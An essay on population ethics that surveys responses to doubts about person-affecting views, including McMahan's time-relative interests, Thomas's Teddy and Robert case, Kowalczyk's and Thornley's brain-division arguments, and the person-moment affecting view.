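Grace hoped someone would point her to whoever had already thought about this better. Several people start from a similar doubt about whether persons are fundamental and reach different conclusions.

### Does it matter who has the experience?

Andrés Gómez Emilsson, who runs the blog Qualia Computing, published a response beneath his copy of Grace's post. He agrees that moments of experience are the right unit for ethics, but he drops the person-affecting restriction. He judges a world by how good or bad the experiences in it feel, whoever has them. On this view, an aspirin is worth taking because it replaces a painful moment with a comfortable one, and Cara's happiness counts as much as Ben's.

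Gómez Emilsson argues that if it is meaningless to ask who is having Alice's experiences once we know all the physical facts, then moral weight must depend on those facts alone. This argument supports less than he wants, because the links of memory and intention between Alice at sixteen and Alice at forty are presumably physical facts too, so they could still affect how much an experience counts.

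He also recommends thinking about the problem as if a single subject lived everybody's life, a hypothesis he calls Open Individualism. The same person would then exist in every world that contains anyone, and even a strict person-affecting view would have to rank those worlds by the experiences in them. But he doesn't think believing the hypothesis is valuable in itself. He asks why we would settle for 95% bliss and 5% awareness that we are all one when we could have pure bliss. Anyone who wants more from the future than bliss will see this as a reason to doubt his starting point.

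A LessWrong reader proposed a unit larger than a person, suggesting that it is hard for future lives to have much positive value except as parts of a single human civilisation, like notes in a piece of music. The value of one person's survival would be a special case. The reader suspected that bad lives are different, since a good note on its own is slightly beautiful but nails on a chalkboard are very ugly anywhere. That would explain why we should avoid creating a wretched child even if we have little reason to create a happy one. But the proposal brings back Grace's problem on a larger scale, because we would have to say which lives belong to the same civilisation.

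Another reader thought person-affecting views were wrong and so saw little reason to rescue them. Grace replied that she also thought they were probably wrong, but that this kind of argument was a substantial part of why. If the views could survive it, she would think them more likely to be right. She also asked whether there were more compelling arguments against them, which would make this one unnecessary.

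### Discounting for weak connections

McMahan keeps the idea that effects on individuals matter, but gives up the assumption that identity is the basis of self-interest. He relies on a case of Parfit's in which a surgeon transplants half of a dying man's brain into the body of each of his two brothers. If only one half survived, the man would seem to survive with it. He can't be both of the people who wake up, because they are two different people. Yet his relation to each of them contains most of what he cares about in surviving. So this relation must be what matters, and unlike identity, it comes in degrees.

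On McMahan's time-relative account of interests, the strength of someone's interest in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and on how closely she is now linked to the self who will receive it. Suppose Alice at sixteen is linked to her adult self with strength one half, whichever career she chooses. The 70 units of welfare she would have as a computer scientist then count for 35 now, and the 30 she would have as a pilot count for 15. McMahan's account concerns what is in her interests, which may differ from what she is interested in, so computer science is better for her even if she longs to be a pilot.

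McMahan counts continuity of consciousness, as well as memory and character, as a link between earlier and later selves. He thinks Alice would have reason to fear being tortured after some process had erased her whole psychology, if her brain stayed conscious throughout. This partly answers Steuwer's example of torture after Alzheimer's disease. But McMahan thinks that continuity of consciousness alone supports much weaker concern, if any, about pleasures or about the distant future, whereas Steuwer would give our later selves full weight.

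It is harder to say which moment's interests should guide us. A fetus has almost no links to its later self, so it has only a weak interest in avoiding an injury that will trouble it for life. McMahan once argued that such injuries are wrong because of the strong interests the person would have later. He now thinks this explanation often fails, for much the same reason that his young philosopher may not regret the job she missed. A woman born with spina bifida may have a husband, children and ambitions that she would never have had in a healthier life.

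### Young Teddy and Old Teddy

Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, tries to build a general theory out of these interests. He imagines a doctor who can save either Teddy, a newborn, or Robert, who is twenty. Whoever she saves will live to sixty and gain 10 units of welfare a year. Suppose Teddy has a full stake in the 30 units he would gain before the age of three, a half stake in the 120 he would gain between three and fifteen, and no stake in the 450 after that. Death would then deprive him of 90 units, while it would deprive Robert of 400. On McMahan's approach, the doctor should save Robert, although saving Teddy would add 200 more units of welfare.

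But suppose that both patients will die in twenty years unless the doctor treats one of them today. Robert has the stronger interest today. In twenty years, however, Teddy will stand to lose 400 units and Robert only 200, and the doctor will wish she had treated Teddy. Adding up everyone's interests over time doesn't solve this, because a headache tomorrow would count once for today's self and again for tomorrow's. The person-moment affecting view has a similar problem with Alice, whose wish to fly counts for more with every year she holds it.

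Thomas suggests starting with a theory that is neutral about creating happy people, and then treating weakly connected stages of a life as if they were different people. In a simple version, one person replaces another at about age nine. Saving the newborn then benefits Young Teddy a little and creates somebody else, Old Teddy.

| | Young Teddy | Old Teddy | Young Robert | Old Robert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
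| Doctor saves Teddy | 90 | 510 | 90 | 110 |
| Doctor saves Robert | 0 | does not exist | 90 | 510 |

Total utilitarianism favours saving Teddy, by 800 to 600. If we count only the three people who exist either way, saving Robert is better, by 600 to 290. Counting this way also gives the right answer when the deaths are twenty years off, because the doctor no longer considers only the interests her patients have today.

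Real people change gradually, so Thomas looks for something that could replace persons in such a theory. One option is that one person gives way to another at a point that is indeterminate. But if Methuselah lives for 969 years and never remembers more than the last 137, each of his years may be as closely linked to the next as any other, so nothing in his psychology would make a new person begin in one year rather than another. Another option is that people consist of mental parts that wear out one by one, like the planks of a ship, so that Methuselah at 200 is partly the person he was at 100, but this depends on a speculative picture of the mind. The philosopher David Lewis held that many overlapping persons share a life like Methuselah's. On that view, many persons would share his hundredth year but only one would have his first, so adding up their welfare would make the hundredth year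 far more important than the first.

Thomas is more hopeful about a relation between moments that doesn't sort them into persons. One moment is a "prudential counterpart" of another if the connection between them is stronger than some threshold. For any given threshold, two moments either are counterparts or are not. But nothing determines exactly where the threshold lies, so he averages over every possible position between 0 and 1. A future moment connected to the present to degree 0.7 passes 70% of these thresholds, so its welfare gets a weight of 0.7.

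Grace listed this sliding scale among her closing options, but she saw no explanation for why anyone who could compare all the moments would still count some for less as incomparable. Thomas's account supplies one. At any given threshold, each moment counts fully or not at all, and its weight is fractional only because there is no single threshold to use, so the result is averaged across thresholds. The averaging is questionable, though, because it treats a threshold with no definite value as if it had a definite but unknown one.

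It also leaves open how a moment that exists in only one world can count. Alice the forty-year-old pilot doesn't exist in the world where Alice chose computing. Thomas counts the pilot's welfare because she is connected to the teenage Alice, who exists in both worlds, but Grace would ask how a connection to somebody else lets the pilot benefit from existing. The best answer may be that the teenager benefits. Grace already accepts that a moment that exists in both worlds can benefit from things it will never feel, provided it wants them. If connection can take the place of wanting, then Alice's later joy is good for her at sixteen even if she never thought to wish for it.

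Thomas admits that his theory is extremely ad hoc, especially about misery. To avoid favouring the creation of wretched people, he adds a rule that new people's welfare counts in full if its total is negative. He slightly prefers a different theory, on which we choose the option that is least regrettable for the people who would exist if we chose it. Suppose Adam's welfare is 0 on his own, and creating Eve would raise it to 1, but her own would be −10. If we don't create Eve, the regret is 1, because Adam could have had 1 more unit. If we do, their total welfare is −9, compared with 0 if we don't, so the regret is 9. Not creating a happy Eve would give no grounds for regret on her behalf, because she would not exist to miss out. This theory would also allow the doctor to save either Teddy or Robert.

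### Do lives matter as packages?

Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, argues that value can't depend on how moments are grouped into lives. Many people think that something bad happens when a person makes a sacrifice and gets nothing in return, even if someone else gains more than that person loses. Suppose Derek makes a sacrifice that will benefit Lefty, the man who later receives the left half of Derek's brain. If the right half perishes, Lefty is Derek, so Derek is rewarded. But suppose surgeons on Mars successfully transplant the right half into another man, Righty. On one common view, Derek then survives as neither man, so his sacrifice goes unrewarded.

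We might therefore have to fly to Mars to find out whether something bad had happened on Earth, even if the Martian operation had no effect here. Kowalczyk finds this implausible, and argues that other accounts of division are no more plausible. If Lefty and Righty shared Derek's body all along, the number of people suffering in front of us today could depend on whether an operation succeeds many years from now. If Lefty and Righty are one man in two places, whether Righty's sacrifice for Lefty is a sacrifice for himself could depend on the details of an operation long ago.

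Kowalczyk rejects Parfit's reason for thinking that identity is unimportant, which is that questions about it can be empty until we stipulate an answer. He thinks stipulating an answer only changes the subject. He compares asking who survives division to asking what Newton's word "mass" referred to. Relativistic mass multiplied by velocity gives momentum, and rest mass is the same in every frame of reference, but no single quantity has both of the properties Newton attributed to mass. Similarly, when someone divides, several relations each play part of the role of personal identity, and none has the best claim to the name. He thinks two people who disagreed only about which relation deserved the name would not be disagreeing about anything that could make the world better or worse.

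This is a more careful version of Grace's claim that there is no real answer about how to group moments, though it applies only to unusual cases. Kowalczyk notes that value may still depend on relations between moments other than belonging to the same life, such as how equal they are in welfare, or on their average welfare. Psychological connectedness seems to be another such relation, in which case his arguments need not count against McMahan's or Thomas's views. They do count against ordinary person-affecting views, on which it matters greatly whether a happy year belongs to an existing life or a new one. On the person-moment affecting view, too, it doesn't matter how moments are grouped into lives, but Kowalczyk doesn't adopt that view. Elsewhere in the thesis he argues that adding a good life always makes a world better.

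### Anna divides

Thornley uses division more directly against person-affecting views, and his argument may be the kind Grace was asking her reader for. In his examples, we can either leave Anna whole or let her live for a while and then divide her into two people, Lefty and Righty, who each inherit her memories and character. The table gives the welfare of each stretch of life.

| | Anna | Lefty | Righty |
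|---|---|---|---|
| No Split | 80 | does not exist | does not exist |
| Split A | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 |

Suppose first that Lefty and Righty are extra people, whose happiness gives us no reason to create them. Then only Anna counts, and we should leave her whole, since 80 is more than 70. But Split A seems much better for her. If only the left half of her brain survived, she would apparently go on to enjoy Lefty's 100 units, and it is hard to see how the other half surviving too could make this a loss. Thornley concludes that a view that opposes Split A doesn't deserve to be called person-affecting.

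Counting Lefty and Righty at half weight makes Split A worth 170, which looks more sensible. But it makes Split C worth only 70, so we should prefer No Split to Split C. Thornley argues that this is also wrong. Split B is better for Anna than No Split, because her own 10 units and Lefty's 90 come to 100, and Righty takes nothing away from her. Split C is better for her than Split B, because it contains more welfare and spreads it more equally. So Split C must be better for her than No Split.

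The remaining option is to count Lefty and Righty in full, as we count people who exist anyway. Split A is then better, by 270 to 80. But this view has problems like those of total utilitarianism. If someone's life would be worth 100, it would be better to divide her immediately into 101 people whose lives are worth 1 each. We might also have to create a happy Lefty and Righty out of one person when we could have relieved somebody else's suffering. And if human beings divided every seventy years, like amoebae, the present generation could have to give up nearly everything good in their lives for a less than one in a million chance that humanity would have a long and splendid future.

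A reader of Thornley's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that dividing people into drab lives isn't worse for anyone. The reader compared it to exchanging a wonderful life for a very long one that is barely worth living at any moment, and suggested that the fault may lie in how we add up welfare within a life. Thornley accepts that division may be better for the original person, but points out that each drab successor is fully connected to someone who could have had a wonderful life. On the sacrifice for future amoeba-people, he says he has run out of arguments, but that it seems to him about as implausible as the ordinary version.

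The same reader suggested giving full weight to the best-off successor and less and less to each of the others. If each weight is half the one before, Anna's successors together can never count for more than twice as much as the best-off one, and no number of drab lives could make up for losing a wonderful one. Split C would be worth 100 and would beat No Split. The drawback is that Righty's welfare counts for less because Lefty exists and is better off. Thornley thinks that the importance of Righty's welfare to Anna should depend only on how Righty and Anna are related, and Kowalczyk's example of the operation on Mars supports him.

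Thornley (2023), in *Papers in Population Ethics*, shows that theories that deduct a fixed amount of value for each new life have a similar problem. Suppose the deduction is 4 units, and each person who results from a division has 1 unit of welfare before dividing again. Every division adds 2 units and subtracts 8. With enough divisions, a world in which every stretch of life is good would be worse than a world full of awful lives. Dropping the deduction for people who result from division avoids this, but brings back the drab successors.

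### Does the person-moment affecting view escape?

Under the person-moment affecting view, we don't have to decide whether Lefty or Righty is Anna. Once the worlds diverge, every moment of Anna's, Lefty's or Righty's life exists in only one of them, whether or not Anna divides. If only experience matters, the two worlds rank equally, even if Lefty and Righty face lives of torture.

If preferences count, the answer depends on what Anna wants before the worlds diverge. Suppose all the welfare in the table lies ahead of her, and she wants each unit of it with a strength of 1, whether it goes to her, Lefty or Righty. Split A is then better by 270 to 80. If she thinks of division as death and wants to avoid it with a strength of 300, No Split is better, however happy Lefty and Righty would have been. Dividing her into 101 people with drab lives would be better only if she, or somebody else at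 a shared moment, wanted that enough, and few people would.

The person-moment affecting view can avoid the problems that come from counting Lefty and Righty in full. It does so by treating everyone's future as extra, so the objection to treating Lefty and Righty that way now applies to everyone. Thornley complained that a person-affecting view should favour what is better for Anna. On this view, Anna's own next year is as much an extra as anything that happens to Lefty, and it can be good for her now only if she wants it. If she had no wishes about her future, a surgeon who could give her forty more happy years would have no reason to do so for her sake.
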